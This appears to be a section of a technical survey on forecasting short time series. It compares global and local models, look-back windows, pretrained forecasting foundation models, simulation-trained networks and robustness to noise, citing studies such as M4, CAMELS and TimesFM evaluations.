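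In experiments with several types of model, Shi and colleagues found that the best look-back window grew with the amount of training data. The type of series mattered even more. For a linear model of exchange rates, the best window was shorter than 30 values with all the training data. For hourly readings from an electricity transformer, the best window was longer than 300 values with only 11% of the data, although the full datasets were similar in size. Exchange rates behave much like a random walk, for which the last value is enough for a forecast, whereas the hourly readings contain daily cycles.

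Other comparisons also found no single best window length. In *GatedLinear* (2026), longer windows improved a linear model's forecasts of traffic and weather, but very long ones made its exchange-rate forecasts worse. The paper suggests outdated information as the reason, but the extra weights that a longer window adds could have the same effect even if the process had not changed. *Channel Dependence, Limited Lookback Windows, and the Simplicity of Datasets* (2025) found that the best window was generally longer for forecasts 720 steps ahead than for shorter horizons.

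Comparing models at only one window length can mislead. *Simple Feedfoward Neural Networks are Almost All You Need for Time Series* (2025) gives the example of a series that repeats exactly every 100 steps. A linear model with a window of 100 steps forecasts it perfectly, but with a window of three steps, a nonlinear model might forecast better. The survey *How Many Parameters Does Forecasting Need?* (2026) reports that changing the window often affects accuracy more than changing the model.

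Huang, Xu and Darlow (2026) searched for the best settings for linear models, including how much of the input to use for normalisation. Normalisation subtracts the input's average and divides by its spread, so the model learns patterns relative to that average. Calculating the average and spread from only the most recent part of the input almost always worked better. Series within the same dataset often needed different settings. The tuned linear models beat transformers, MLPs and convolutional networks on six of eight benchmarks, though part of that lead may come from tuning them more thoroughly than the other models.

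The result on normalisation suggests that a forecaster can use different amounts of history to estimate different parts of a series. If the shop's overall sales have shifted but its seasonal pattern has not, the forecaster can estimate the current level from the last few months and the January slump from all three Januaries.

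## Training one model on many related series

The shop has only three Januaries of data, but if it belongs to a chain, a global model can also learn from the other branches' Januaries.

Training one model on many series gives it more examples per weight. Suppose a retailer has 1,000 series of 50 monthly observations. With a 12-month window, each series yields 38 examples. An MLP with 12 inputs and 25 hidden units has 351 weights, so a network trained on one series has about nine weights for every example. A network of the same size trained on all the series has 38,000 examples, or about 108 for every weight.

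### How different the series can be

The extra examples help less if the series follow different rules. Suppose that in series $i$, $y = \beta_i x + \varepsilon$, where $x$ has variance 1 and the noise has variance $\sigma^2$. The coefficients $\beta_i$ vary between series with variance $\tau^2$. With $K$ independent series of $T$ examples each, estimation adds the following amounts to the expected squared error:

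$$\text{local: } \frac{\sigma^2}{T}, \qquad \text{global: } \frac{\sigma^2}{KT} + \tau^2\left(1-\frac{1}{K}\right).$$

Local models and the global model perform equally well at $T = \sigma^2/\tau^2$, whatever the number of series. If the noise variance is 1 and the coefficients have a standard deviation of 0.2, local models overtake the global one after 25 examples. With a standard deviation of 0.1, they overtake it after 100. Doubling the noise variance doubles both figures, so more noise favours the global model.

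The number of series affects how much pooling helps. With 36 examples per series and a standard deviation of 0.1, a local model adds 0.028 to the squared error. Pooling two series lowers this to 0.019, and pooling 40 lowers it to 0.010. A compromise that moves each local estimate about three-quarters of the way towards the average of all 40 lowers it further, to roughly 0.008.

### Why one function can fit dissimilar series

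The calculation above gives the global model a single coefficient. A more flexible global model can treat different series differently. *Principles and Algorithms for Forecasting Groups of Time Series* (Montero-Manso and Hyndman, 2020) proves that such a model can in principle match any set of local models, even if the series have nothing in common.

A local method is a fixed procedure, so it gives identical histories the same forecast. We can list every history in the collection beside its local forecast, and this list defines a single function. A global model that represents this function makes the same forecasts as all the local models. The argument fails for regression in general, because two tasks can have the same inputs but different right answers. For example, if the only input is temperature, no single function can predict both ice-cream sales and umbrella sales.

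The function may need a series' whole history, because two series with different local forecasts can share their last few values. For the same reason, global networks needed longer look-back windows than local ones in tests by Butera and colleagues.

A list of memorised forecasts is not much use for new data, so Montero-Manso and Hyndman also compared how far test error can exceed training error. Scale the errors to lie between 0 and 1, and let each series supply $N$ effectively independent examples. Suppose the local method chooses from $|\mathcal{H}|$ possible rules for each series, and the global method chooses one rule from $|\mathcal{J}|$ for all of them. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the average gap is less than

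$$\text{local: } \sqrt{\frac{K\log|\mathcal{H}|+\log(2/\delta)}{2NK}}, \qquad \text{global: } \sqrt{\frac{\log|\mathcal{J}|+\log(2/\delta)}{2NK}}.$$

A local method that picks one of three rules for each of 1,000 series has $3^{1000}$ possible combinations to choose from. Its complexity grows with the number of series, which cancels the benefit of the extra data. The global method's complexity stays the same, so its bound shrinks as series are added.

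The local AR(5) models for the retailer's 1,000 series have 6,000 coefficients in total. If the computer stores each coefficient as a 64-bit number, the bound for these models would be 1.7 even if all the examples were independent. This guarantees nothing, since errors cannot exceed 1. The bound for the global network, which has 351 weights, is 0.45. That is still far too loose to predict the network's accuracy, but it explains how a large global network can overfit less than a collection of 1,000 small models.

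A smaller bound does not guarantee better forecasts. The global model must also fit the training data about as well as the local models do, and training may not find a suitable function even though the proof shows that one exists. The bounds assume that the series are independent, and they apply to the average over all series. For any one series, a local method choosing from the same rules has the better guarantee, so pooling could worsen the forecasts for a branch with unusual customers even if it improves the chain's forecasts on average.

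On data from several forecasting competitions, Montero-Manso and Hyndman found that local methods had lower training errors than global ones, but their errors rose more on new data, as the bounds suggest. On 617 monthly series from the first M-competition, a global autoregression with 25 lags forecast better than automatic ARIMA, which used about 1,600 parameters across the collection. The global model's error fell by almost 30% between 12 and 13 lags, as it began to capture the yearly cycle, although it was given no information that the data were monthly.

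### The M4 competition

Entrants in the 2018 M4 competition had to forecast 100,000 series. According to *The M4 Competition* (2018), none of the six pure machine learning entries was more accurate than a simple combination of exponential smoothing methods, and only one beat persistence with seasonal adjustment.

The winner, Slawek Smyl, combined exponential smoothing with a recurrent neural network, which processes a series one step at a time and carries information forward. In outline, the forecast was

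$$\hat{y}_{T+h} = \text{level}_T \times \text{seasonal factor}_{T+h} \times \text{network output}_h .$$

Each series had its own smoothing weights and seasonal factors, the few quantities that differ most between series. The network learned its weights, which need the most data, from many series together. The program fitted both parts at the same time.

It is unclear how much of Smyl's win came from pooling, because the entry also differed from the others in its design and in how it averaged many networks. Later tests on the same data isolate the effect of pooling better. Montero-Manso and Hyndman fitted one quadratic autoregression with 24 coefficients to the 23,000 yearly series. Its MASE of 3.01 would have placed it second in the competition on those series. They had the advantage of trying several models and window lengths after the test data were public, but such a small model could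 hardly have done so well by overfitting.

Pooling had a less clear advantage in the 2022 test on M3 data by Makridakis and colleagues, where networks trained on all the series narrowly beat a combination of two local methods.

Mixing very different series also has a drawback. Montero-Manso and Hyndman put the whole M4 collection, from yearly to hourly data, into one training set and forecast one step ahead from the last 12 values.

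| Method | MASE |
|---|---:|
| Local ARIMA | 0.762 |
| Local exponential smoothing | 0.764 |
| Global linear model | 0.928 |
| Separate global linear model for each frequency | 0.856 |
| Global network | 0.815 |
| Separate global network for each frequency | 0.763 |
| Global network with frequency and other features as inputs | 0.760 |

The plain global models were clearly less accurate than the local ones. Twelve values may not be enough to show whether a series is monthly or hourly, and the network caught up once it was given the frequency, without needing separate training for each one. The short window also hurt the global models. On the monthly series from the first M-competition, adding a thirteenth lag had made a large difference.

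In another test, they split the monthly M4 series at random into ten groups and fitted a separate global linear model to each. Accuracy improved, although each model had only a tenth of the data. They conclude that the single linear model was too simple for so large a collection. But random groups of thousands of series should all have nearly the same best linear rule. Another possible explanation is that a few extreme series distorted the single model's fit, and splitting limited their effect to the groups that contained them.

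### Varying the length, number and similarity of series

In *Global Models for Time Series Forecasting*, Hewamalage, Bergmeir and Bandara (2020) used simulated series to control factors that are mixed together in real collections. They generated 1,000 datasets for each setting of a linear process with three lags. The table gives the average sMAPE for forecasts up to three steps ahead.

| Method | 1 series of 1,800 values | 100 series of 18 | 100 series of 180 | 100 series of 180, different coefficients |
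|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Local AR(3) | 17.5 | 19.5 | 21.2 | 20.0 |
| Local AR(10) | 17.6 | 32.9 | 21.6 | 20.3 |
| Global linear, 3 lags | – | 17.7 | 21.1 | 21.7 |
| Global recurrent network, 3 lags | 18.0 | 18.1 | 21.4 | 21.8 |
| Global recurrent network, 10 lags | – | – | 21.2 | 20.9 |

The first two columns use the same 1,800 values, either as one series or cut into 100 pieces. Splitting the series nearly doubled the error of the local AR(10) model but made almost no difference to the recurrent network. For a global model, many short histories can therefore replace one long one if they all follow the same rule.

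With 180 values per series, local and global models were about equally accurate. When each series had its own coefficients, the local models were more accurate. A longer window helped the global network in that case, but the global linear model did no better with ten lags than with three. It gives each lag the same weight in every series, so unlike the network, it cannot use older values to identify the rule a series follows.

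Pooling was more useful when the rule was harder to learn. Hewamalage and colleagues also simulated a threshold process, which switches between linear rules depending on a past value. A local threshold model, which had the correct form, was best with a single series of 6,000 values. With 100 series of 60 values, its sMAPE was 22.3, compared with 20.6 for the global recurrent network. Even when each series had 240 values and its own coefficients, the local threshold model had an error of 29.1, compared with 25.8 for a global tree-based model. Estimating each threshold rule separately evidently added more error than ignoring some of the differences between them.

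They then mixed series from four versions of a chaotic process and gave the global models a label showing which version each series came from. This lowered the recurrent network's MASE from 0.87 to 0.84 but did not help the linear model, probably because the label changes only that model's constant and not its response to past values. However, the network took about three hours to train and test on one threshold dataset, while the global linear model took less than half a second.

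A program can learn from related series how to set up a separate model for a new series, instead of fitting one model to all of them. *Tailored Forecasting from Short Time Series via Meta-learning* (2025) proposes this for short records, because machine learning models often generalise poorly between systems with different dynamics.

### River flows: more years or more rivers

With river data, researchers can vary the length of the histories and the number of series separately. In *The Proper Care and Feeding of CAMELS*, Gauch, Mai and Lin (2019) predicted daily flow in up to 531 US river basins. Their models used recent measured weather and 27 fixed properties of each basin, such as its area, slope and soil, but did not use past flows as inputs. An operational forecast would be less accurate because it would rely on forecast weather.

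Hydrologists usually report the Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency,

$$\text{NSE} = 1 - \frac{\sum_t (y_t-\hat{y}_t)^2}{\sum_t (y_t-\bar{y})^2},$$

which is 1 for a perfect prediction and 0 for one no better than the average flow $\bar{y}$ in the test period. The table gives the median NSE, with the LSTM first and XGBoost second.

| Basins | 3 years | 6 years | 9 years |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 13 | 0.43 / 0.41 | 0.57 / 0.49 | 0.63 / 0.54 |
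| 26 | 0.48 / 0.43 | 0.61 / 0.53 | 0.64 / 0.57 |
| 53 | 0.56 / 0.48 | 0.64 / 0.58 | 0.68 / 0.61 |
| 265 | 0.65 / 0.55 | 0.71 / 0.63 | 0.73 / 0.65 |
| 531 | 0.68 / 0.57 | 0.72 / 0.64 | 0.74 / 0.66 |

More years and more basins both helped, but a year of data from the same rivers helped more than a year from others. The LSTM reached an NSE of 0.63 with nine years from 13 basins (117 basin-years), but only 0.56 with three years from 53 basins (159 basin-years). It was tested on the same basins it was trained on, so each extra year added information about the rivers it had to predict. Data from enough other rivers could still make up for short records. With three years from all 531 basins, the LSTM did as well as with nine years from 53.

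The LSTM's lead over XGBoost grew with the number of basins. With 13 basins and three or six years of data, the difference was not statistically significant. The LSTM also needed a look-back window suited to the amount of data, from 10 days for the smallest training sets to 365 for the largest. Gauch and colleagues appear to have chosen the windows by their accuracy in the test period, which makes both models look more accurate than they are. The effect may be larger for the LSTM, because they tried five windows for it and three for XGBoost.

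They also compared the networks with a traditional hydrological model that earlier work had fitted to nine years of data from each basin separately. The LSTM, also trained on nine years of data, overtook that model once the number of training basins reached somewhere between 26 and 53.

*Never train a Long Short-Term Memory (LSTM) network on a single basin* (Kratzert, Gauch and colleagues, 2024) compared one LSTM trained on all 531 basins with 531 separate ones, each tuned for its own basin on about nine years of data. The shared LSTM was better overall. Two traditional hydrological models, however, did better when fitted to each basin separately. Those models already contain a description of how rain becomes river flow, so data from other basins helps them much less.

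Floods show one reason for the difference. The internal values of an LSTM lie between −1 and 1, and the last layer of these networks computes a weighted sum of them. The prediction can therefore never exceed

$$b + \sum_i |w_i|,$$

where $b$ and the $w_i$ are the constant and the weights of that layer. A network trained on a river with no large floods has had no reason to learn large weights. In the ten-year test period, more than 6,000 daily flows were above the limit of the network trained on that basin, compared with 10 above the limit of the global network. That is only about 0.3% of all the days, but they include the ones that matter most for flood warnings. Part of this problem comes from the design of the network and not from the lack of data, since a linear regression has no such ceiling.

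Kratzert and colleagues also tested whether it is better to pool only similar basins. Grouping basins by region or physical properties gave better results than random groups of about the same size, but no grouping did as well as training on all 531 basins. In this collection, the extra data helped more than the greater differences between basins hurt, perhaps because the model also received each basin's properties.

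In some basins, a network trained on a smaller group of basins or on that basin alone did significantly better than the global network. Kratzert and colleagues could not reliably predict which basins these were from the basins' properties or from accuracy in the training and validation periods. Their advice never to train on a single basin is therefore reasonable for LSTMs, at least where public data from hundreds of other rivers exist. The advice does not extend to simpler models, as their results for traditional models show.

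### Different scales and shared shocks

Series of different sizes need some adjustment before pooling. Suppose one branch sells 10,000 units a month and another sells 100. If a model misses both by 5%, the larger branch contributes 10,000 times as much to the squared error, so the smaller one will have almost no effect on training. The usual remedy is to divide each series by its own average size.

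Rescaling each series can remove useful information. For example, the share of time that vehicles occupy a road lane cannot exceed 1, and a model can't use a value's distance from that limit without the original scale. Across their datasets, Montero-Manso and Hyndman found that rescaling reduced a global network's MASE by 5% but increased its absolute error in the original units by 2%. When they rescaled the series and gave the network the original scale as an extra input, both errors were lower than without rescaling, although the absolute error was only 0.4% lower.

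Pooling also helps less when the same shocks affect all the series. A cold January may keep customers away from every branch, so 40 branches do not provide 40 independent Januaries. If random variation has a standard deviation of $\sigma$ in each branch and a correlation of $\rho$ between branches, the average January over $K$ branches and $T$ years has a standard error of

$$\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{T}}\sqrt{\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{K}}.$$

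In the earlier example of one shop with $\sigma = 100$ units and three years of data, the standard error was 58 units. With 40 branches, it falls to 9 if the branches are independent, but only to 33 if their correlation is 0.3. Even a thousand branches would leave it at about 32, so measuring a January slump of 40 units reliably would require more years of data.

Correlation between branches matters less when estimating how one month's sales depend on the previous month's. If every branch follows the same AR(1) process, the estimation errors of two branches have a correlation of $\rho^2$, or 0.09 in this example. The 40 branches then count as about nine independent ones, compared with about three for the January average.

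### Sharing only the seasonal pattern

A forecaster can estimate one seasonal pattern from all the series and fit everything else to each series separately. Branches, for example, may differ in size and growth but all sell more in December. Sharing the pattern across ten products that each need 12 seasonal factors cuts the number of factors to estimate from 120 to 12. Products of different sizes can share the factors if the model expresses them as percentages of each product's own level.

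*Cross-Learning with Short Seasonal Time Series* (Chen, Boylan and Svetunkov, 2023) develops a form of exponential smoothing in which related series can share smoothing weights, starting values or whole components. For example, the series can start with the same seasonal pattern and then each develop their own. A program selects what to share within each group.

They tested it on monthly Walmart sales, using 57 seasonal series in seven product groups and 12 non-seasonal series in four groups. They trained the models on either 51 or 24 months and forecast the same final year. The table gives the median absolute error relative to persistence for the seasonal series.

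| Training history | Separate exponential smoothing | With sharing |
|---|---:|---:|
| 24 months | 1.003 | 0.974 |
| 51 months | 0.924 | 0.888 |

With 24 months of data, separate models did no better than persistence, and sharing improved them slightly. Chen and colleagues conclude that sharing helps especially when data are limited. For the seasonal series, however, sharing reduced the error by 2.9% with the short history and 3.9% with the long one. Using the longer history reduced the error more, by about 9% even with sharing.

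These gains may not come only from the seasonal pattern, because the program could also share other parts of the model. With one test year and strongly related series, small differences could easily be due to chance. However, Chen and colleagues cite earlier evidence for sharing, from a 2004 study by Dekker and others of 56 products in three families. In that study, a common smoothing weight for the seasonal factors gave better forecasts than separate weights.

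## Forecasters trained beforehand on other or simulated data

If the shop belonged to no chain, it would have no other branches to learn from, but it could still use a pretrained forecaster, usually called a time series foundation model. The weights are already fixed, so a model with a billion of them does not need more months of sales than one with a million. The forecast's accuracy depends on whether the shop's sales behave like the series used in pretraining.

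### Pretraining as a prior

Current systems vary greatly in size. Amazon's Chronos-2 has about 119 million parameters and Google's TimesFM 2.5 about 200 million. Toto 2.0, from the software company Datadog, comes in five sizes from 4 million to 2.5 billion. TiRex-2, from the Austrian company NXAI, uses 38 million of its 82 million parameters when it forecasts a single series. *LiveHouse-TS* (2026) compares such models on ten datasets from a benchmark that keeps adding new data. In its tests, pretrained models forecast better than statistical methods overall, and TimesFM 2.5 and Salesforce's Moirai 2.0 ranked best on average.

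Pretraining works like ordinary training, but on a collection of millions of stretches from many different series. To keep its average squared error low, the model has to forecast roughly the average of what followed similar stretches in the collection. The collection therefore acts as a Bayesian prior, which is what a forecaster assumes before seeing the new data.

Dai and colleagues analyse the effect with a regression whose coefficients come from a known distribution. Take one coefficient and an input with variance 1. Let the noise variance be $\sigma^2$, and let the coefficient vary between series with variance $\tau^2$. A forecaster that knows this distribution and sees $T$ examples has an added error of

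$$\frac{\sigma^2}{T+\sigma^2/\tau^2}, \qquad \text{compared with } \frac{\sigma^2}{T} \text{ without a prior.}$$

The prior helps as much as $\sigma^2/\tau^2$ extra examples would, where $\sigma^2$ is the noise variance and $\tau$ is the standard deviation of the coefficients. This is also the history length at which local models become as accurate as a global one. If the noise variance is 1 and the coefficients have a standard deviation of 0.2, the prior is equivalent to 25 examples. It cuts the added error by 41% when the history has 36 examples, but by only 2% when it has 1,000. Doubling the noise variance makes the prior equivalent to 50 examples, so pretraining should help most when a series is short and noisy.

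A prior can also make a forecast worse. In the same example, this happens if the shop's true coefficient is more than 0.33 from the collection's average. A shop with unusual customers might get better forecasts from a method that assumes less.

### Reading a rule from the input

A real pretrained model only approximates this ideal forecaster. To see how closely, Dai and colleagues simulated three processes, in which the next value depends on the previous value, on the value eight steps back, or on whether the previous value was positive. Each process had two versions with opposite signs. They chose series whose last 96 values left the sign uncertain, so a model had to infer it from older values.

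The table gives the error relative to the best possible forecast, divided by the error of persistence. The pretrained models received all the values as input. DLinear, a linear model, trained on a separate series with the same rule and then forecast from 96 values.

| Process | TimesFM 2.5, 96 values | TimesFM 2.5, 2,048 values | Chronos-2, 2,048 values | DLinear, trained on 1,024 | DLinear, trained on 8,192 |
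|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Previous value | 0.32 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.28 | 0.13 |
| Eight steps back | 0.33 | 0.16 | 0.26 | 0.32 | 0.12 |
| Sign of previous value | 0.37 | 0.23 | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.23 |

TimesFM forecast two of the three processes as well with 2,048 values as DLinear did after training on 8,192, so pretraining reduced the history needed by about three-quarters.

A simpler method would have saved far more. On the first process, always forecasting the mean scores 0.30, while a regression on the last value alone, fitted to the same 2,048 values, would score about 0.02. That regression has the right form and only one coefficient to estimate, whereas DLinear has a weight for each of its 96 inputs. TimesFM has no coefficients to estimate, but it has to allow for many kinds of process. Chronos-2 did particularly badly on the eight-step rule. When the sign of the rule changed, its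 forecasts moved only 13% as far as they should have.

Dai and colleagues also looked for the rule inside TimesFM. They measured how its internal state changed when it was given 512 values of a series instead of only the last 96. They averaged this difference over four series and added it to the model's state when it was given only the last 96 values of a new series with the same rule. The forecast error fell by 7.5%. So the model does extract some reusable information about the rule from its input, though a small effect from one layer is little evidence of how complete that information is.

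### Equal histories for trained and pretrained models

Dai and colleagues tested DLinear, PatchTST and nine pretrained models on increasingly long real histories from 23 tasks, including electricity demand, traffic, weather, river flow, cloud computing and retail sales. DLinear and PatchTST trained on between 1,024 and 8,192 values from each task and then forecast from the latest 96. The pretrained models received as many values as the other two trained on, but directly as input.

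Longer histories improved both trained models, but the pretrained models' average error was lower at every history length and horizon. PatchTST closed part of the gap as the history grew, and it might have overtaken the pretrained models with a history longer than 8,192 values, the longest tested.

The comparison favoured the pretrained models in two ways. They received up-to-date history at every forecast date, while the trained models kept the weights they had learned before the first date. Forecast dates were 720 steps apart, so the training data became more and more out of date. The trained models were also limited to 96 recent values.

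A second experiment shows how much that limit matters. The table gives errors for forecasts 96 steps ahead, averaged over training histories of 4,096 and 8,192 values. An error of 1 equals that of the seasonal naive method.

| Model | 96 values as input | 512 values as input |
|---|---:|---:|
| DLinear | 1.04 | 0.89 |
| PatchTST | 0.91 | 0.86 |
| TimesFM 2.5, as released | 1.04 | 0.80 |
| TimesFM 2.5, after further training on the task | 0.83 | 0.75 |

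With 96 values, the released TimesFM did slightly worse than the seasonal naive method and clearly worse than PatchTST, which had learned from thousands of earlier values. In six of the 23 tasks, the readings come every five or ten minutes, so 96 values cover less than a day. A model that sees less than a day of data cannot copy yesterday's pattern, and it cannot learn that pattern from pretraining on other series.

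Further training improved TimesFM on 20 of the 23 tasks and made it worse on one. *Foundation Models and Fine-Tuning* (Laglil, Pracca and colleagues, 2026) also found that further training consistently improved pretrained forecasters. But doubling the training history to 8,192 values barely changed the result. TimesFM's error fell from 0.833 to 0.819 with the short input and rose from 0.745 to 0.754 with the long one.

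The training procedure affected PatchTST's score more than extra history did. With 96 inputs and 8,192 training values, PatchTST scored 0.833 in the first experiment, where the researchers retrained it on the whole record after using the latest part for validation, and 0.914 in the second, where they did not. This difference of 0.081 is larger than the 0.052 that the model gained from eight times as much history. Other details of training also differed, so retraining may not explain all of the difference.

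Every task had more than 1,000 observations before the forecast date, so these results show that pretrained models compete well when there is plenty of data, but not how well they perform with 36 months of data.

### How much input and how large a model

Dai and colleagues summarised the accuracy of 21 pretrained models in a formula with five fitted numbers:

$$\log R = 0.966 + 0.0429\log H - 0.3621\log L - 0.00185\,\log N\log L + 0.0222\,(\log L)^2 .$$

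Here $R$ is the error relative to the seasonal naive method, $H$ is the horizon, $L$ is the number of input values, and $N$ is the number of active parameters in millions. Logarithms are natural. The squared term makes each doubling of the input help less than the one before. The product term makes a larger model more useful when it has more input.

For a horizon of 96 steps, the formula gives these errors:

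| Input values | 22 million parameters | 2.5 billion parameters |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 128 | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| 512 | 0.76 | 0.72 |
| 1,024 | 0.73 | 0.68 |
| 2,048 | 0.70 | 0.66 |
| 4,096 | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| 8,192 | 0.71 | 0.65 |

When inputs are short, their length matters much more than model size. Increasing the input from 512 to 1,024 values lowers the small model's error about as much as making the model 110 times larger.

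Setting the slope with respect to $\log L$ to zero gives the input length at which further history stops helping:

$$L_\star = \exp\left(\frac{0.3621+0.00185\log N}{2\times 0.0222}\right).$$

With the unrounded coefficients, this is about 3,900 values for 22 million parameters and 4,800 for 2.5 billion. Neither figure is a sharp limit, since the fitted error for a model with 100 million parameters varies by only about 1% between 4,000 and 8,000 values. Only nine of the 21 models accepted 8,192 values, and only 12 of the tasks had that many at every forecast date. On a subset with complete data, doubling the input from 1,024 to 2,048 values reduced the error by 3.5%, doubling it again reduced the error by 1.3%, and longer inputs increased it slightly. The plateau may be due as much to how these models handle long inputs as to how little information old data adds, since DLinear and PatchTST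 still improved when their training history grew from 4,096 to 8,192 values.

The evidence for an effect of model size is weaker than the evidence for input length. The full formula missed the fitted results by 10.1% on average, and a version without model size missed them by 10.0%. On separate published results, the full formula was slightly better, at 12.8% against 13.0%, but the difference could easily be due to chance. The formula did predict the errors of the five Toto models, which Dai and colleagues left out of the fit, to within 1.1% at 2,048 inputs and 1.5% at 4,096. But those figures are averages over five horizons, and the typical miss on individual Toto results was 11.5%.

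For the shop, extending the formula to 36 inputs and a 12-month horizon gives an error of 1.03, about the same as copying last year's sales. That estimate is weak evidence because the study's shortest input was 128 values and none of its tasks used monthly data. The interval between values also matters, since 36 inputs cover three yearly cycles in monthly data but only three hours in five-minute readings.

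### Networks trained on simulated short series

Tests on short series are easier to set up with simulated data. In *The Simulacrum*, Montero-Manso and Scharth (2026) trained networks entirely on simulated series of the same lengths as those they wanted to forecast. Their program draws the parameters of a process at random, simulates a short series from it, and has the network estimate the parameters or forecast the next values. It then adjusts the network's weights to reduce the error and repeats with new parameters. The user chooses the prior by deciding which processes to simulate.

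They first considered simple exponential smoothing with 16 observations and a smoothing weight $\alpha$ that was equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. Maximum likelihood, the standard method, picks the value of $\alpha$ that makes the observed series most probable. Its estimates of $\alpha$ had a mean squared error of 0.093, compared with 0.037 for the network's. Maximum likelihood did worse than ignoring the data and always guessing 0.5, which would give an error of $1/12$, or about 0.083.

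A conventional Bayesian estimate with the same prior had an error of 0.039, so the gain comes almost entirely from the prior. The network adds speed, because after training it handles each new series in a single pass. Its estimates lean towards the middle of the range, too high when $\alpha$ is small and too low when it is large. When $\alpha$ was close to zero, maximum likelihood was more accurate.

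The advantage held for more complicated models. With 12 to 64 observations from an AR(5) process, the network had lower error than maximum likelihood on all five coefficients. For the third coefficient, its squared error was 0.073, against 0.143 for maximum likelihood. Another network learned to identify which form of exponential smoothing had produced a series. The usual procedure, which selects a form by AICc, found a trend in about 23% of the series that had none, compared with about 2% for the network. But the network missed more of the real trends, roughly 7% against 4%.

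Montero-Manso and Scharth counted how many simulations the network needed before it forecast better than maximum likelihood on more than half of the test series. The number rose as the series grew from 16 to 32 and then 64 values, and it was higher for a seasonal model than for simple smoothing. Maximum likelihood is close to optimal on long series, so a network has to be very precise to improve on it. Short series leave more room for improvement, so even a roughly trained network can do better.

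These tests generated the training and test data with the same kinds of process, so the prior was correct by design. The M1 competition is a harder test. It has 1,001 real series, including 144 with fewer than 20 observations. The table gives the median absolute percentage error.

| Method | 1 step ahead | 6 steps | 12 steps | 18 steps |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Persistence with seasonal adjustment | 4.8 | 10.8 | 10.4 | 12.6 |
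| Holt-Winters exponential smoothing | 4.4 | 9.6 | 10.1 | 12.2 |
| Chronos-2 | 5.2 | 10.9 | 10.1 | 12.2 |
| Network trained on simulated smoothing processes | 4.3 | 8.9 | 9.1 | 11.9 |

Chronos-2 did slightly worse than seasonally adjusted persistence 1 and 6 steps ahead, and slightly better 12 and 18 steps ahead. Holt-Winters, a method from around 1960, did at least as well as Chronos-2 throughout. The network trained on simulated data had the lowest error of the four at every horizon in the table. Its prior contained only exponential smoothing processes with the right seasonal periods, which evidently suited short business and economic series better than Chronos-2's much broader prior.

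Montero-Manso and Scharth designed the simulations with the competition's frequencies and horizons in mind, so the result is not a neutral ranking. Chronos-2 was also better eight steps ahead when measured by average instead of median percentage error, at 18.2 against 18.7. Still, the result is the most relevant evidence here for a shop with 36 months of data, and it suggests that a general pretrained model may offer little over well-chosen exponential smoothing.

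A second network, trained on mixtures of ARIMA and exponential smoothing processes, reached a MASE of 3.01 on the yearly M4 series, which were not in its training data. The global quadratic autoregression that Montero-Manso and Hyndman had fitted to those series reached the same MASE.

Other researchers have built broader simulated collections. ForecastPFN was trained on artificial series drawn from a prior designed for forecasting. TabPFN-TS uses a model trained only on artificial tables and gives it the dates as extra columns, which is enough for competitive forecasts. SarSim0 trained standard networks on simulated seasonal ARIMA processes, and the networks forecast real series better than an automatic ARIMA program. This could be because, as Montero-Manso and Scharth explain, the ARIMA program chooses one model and treats its estimated coefficients as exact, while a network trained on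 many simulations learns to average over the models that could have produced the series.

Simulated data is easy to generate, but some processes require a great deal of it. Takemoto (2025), in *Scaling Law for Large-Scale Pre-Training Using Chaotic Time Series*, trained transformers on up to 10 billion examples from the Lorenz equations for each horizon. The number of examples needed to keep the same accuracy grew exponentially with the horizon. The result comes from one system and one set of models, but it is consistent with the exponential growth of small errors in chaotic systems.

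### Forecasting chaos from a few values

Very short series can be enough when the process is simple and free of noise. The logistic map, a model of population growth, gives each value as

$$x_{n+1} = \mu\,x_n(1-x_n).$$

Anyone who knows that a population follows the logistic map, $x_{t+1} = \mu x_t(1 - x_t)$, can calculate $\mu$ from two successive values. If the population goes from 0.4 to 0.888, then $\mu = 0.888/(0.4 \times 0.6) = 3.7$. A learned forecaster is not given this equation, but it can learn the equation's form from related series.

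METAFORS, the method in *Tailored Forecasting from Short Time Series via Meta-learning*, first trains a separate forecaster on each of several long series. It then cuts those series into short pieces and trains a second network to predict, from each piece, the weights of the forecaster trained on the series it came from. Given a new short series, the second network produces a new set of weights and a starting state for the forecaster's memory, which would otherwise need a long run of recent values to settle.

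After training on five long series with $\mu$ between 3.7 and 3.8, METAFORS reproduced the behaviour of the logistic map over much of the range of $\mu$ from 2.9 to 4, using five values of each new series. Some of the new series settled into regular cycles, although all the training series were chaotic. Results were still good with two values. A forecaster trained on the five values alone failed. A single forecaster trained on all the long series together also failed, because it learned an average of their rules.

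In a harder test on the Lorenz equations, METAFORS was given 20 readings of one of the system's three variables. It forecast an average of 139 steps before its error exceeded that variable's standard deviation. It had already been trained on nine series of 6,000 readings each from related systems, so the method still needs a lot of data, but little of it has to come from the system being forecast.

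Measurement error quickly makes so few values less informative. In the logistic example, an error of 0.03 in the second value changes the calculated $\mu$ by 0.125, more than the whole range of $\mu$ in the training series. In the Lorenz tests, METAFORS tolerated noise of up to about 1% of the standard deviation of the training series. At 10% or more, it remained reliable only if its training series contained similar noise. The second network needs noisy training series to learn how much of the small differences between values to ignore, because with clean ones it learns to treat every difference as information about the rule.

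All these tests used low-dimensional simulated systems closely related to those in the training collection. Sales records contain far more than 10% noise, and nobody knows the equations behind them, so the shop should not expect useful forecasts from five months of data.

### Noise and faults in the input

Pretrained forecasters can be sensitive to noisy inputs even though they have learned from many noisy real series. In *EIDOS*, Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026) added random noise, with a standard deviation up to 0.8 times that of the series, to the inputs of several models on GIFT-Eval, a standard benchmark. The accuracy of Chronos-2 and Moirai 2.0, measured by a score that compares the whole predicted distribution with the outcome, fell rapidly as the noise increased.

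Some loss of accuracy was unavoidable, because noise hides information from every method. The test compared each model with its own performance on clean data and included no simple method, so it does not show whether exponential smoothing would have lost less accuracy. Zhou and colleagues were also presenting a competing model, EIDOS, which they designed to be less sensitive to noise.

*TS-Fault* (2026) tested 21 models on series with faults that changed their structure, breaking either their usual cycles or the usual relations between variables. TimesFM had the second-lowest squared error on clean data, but under the faults, TimesFM, Chronos and Moirai had the three highest errors. *TS-Fault* suggests that these models rely on learned expectations, such as smoothness and regular cycles, and cannot adapt when a fault breaks those patterns. This matches the calculation above, in which a strong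 prior makes forecasts worse once the true rule is far enough from what the prior assumes. But the faults were severe for other models too. Under one type of fault, the error of the worst model trained on the data itself rose about 400-fold.

### Small models trained on the same series

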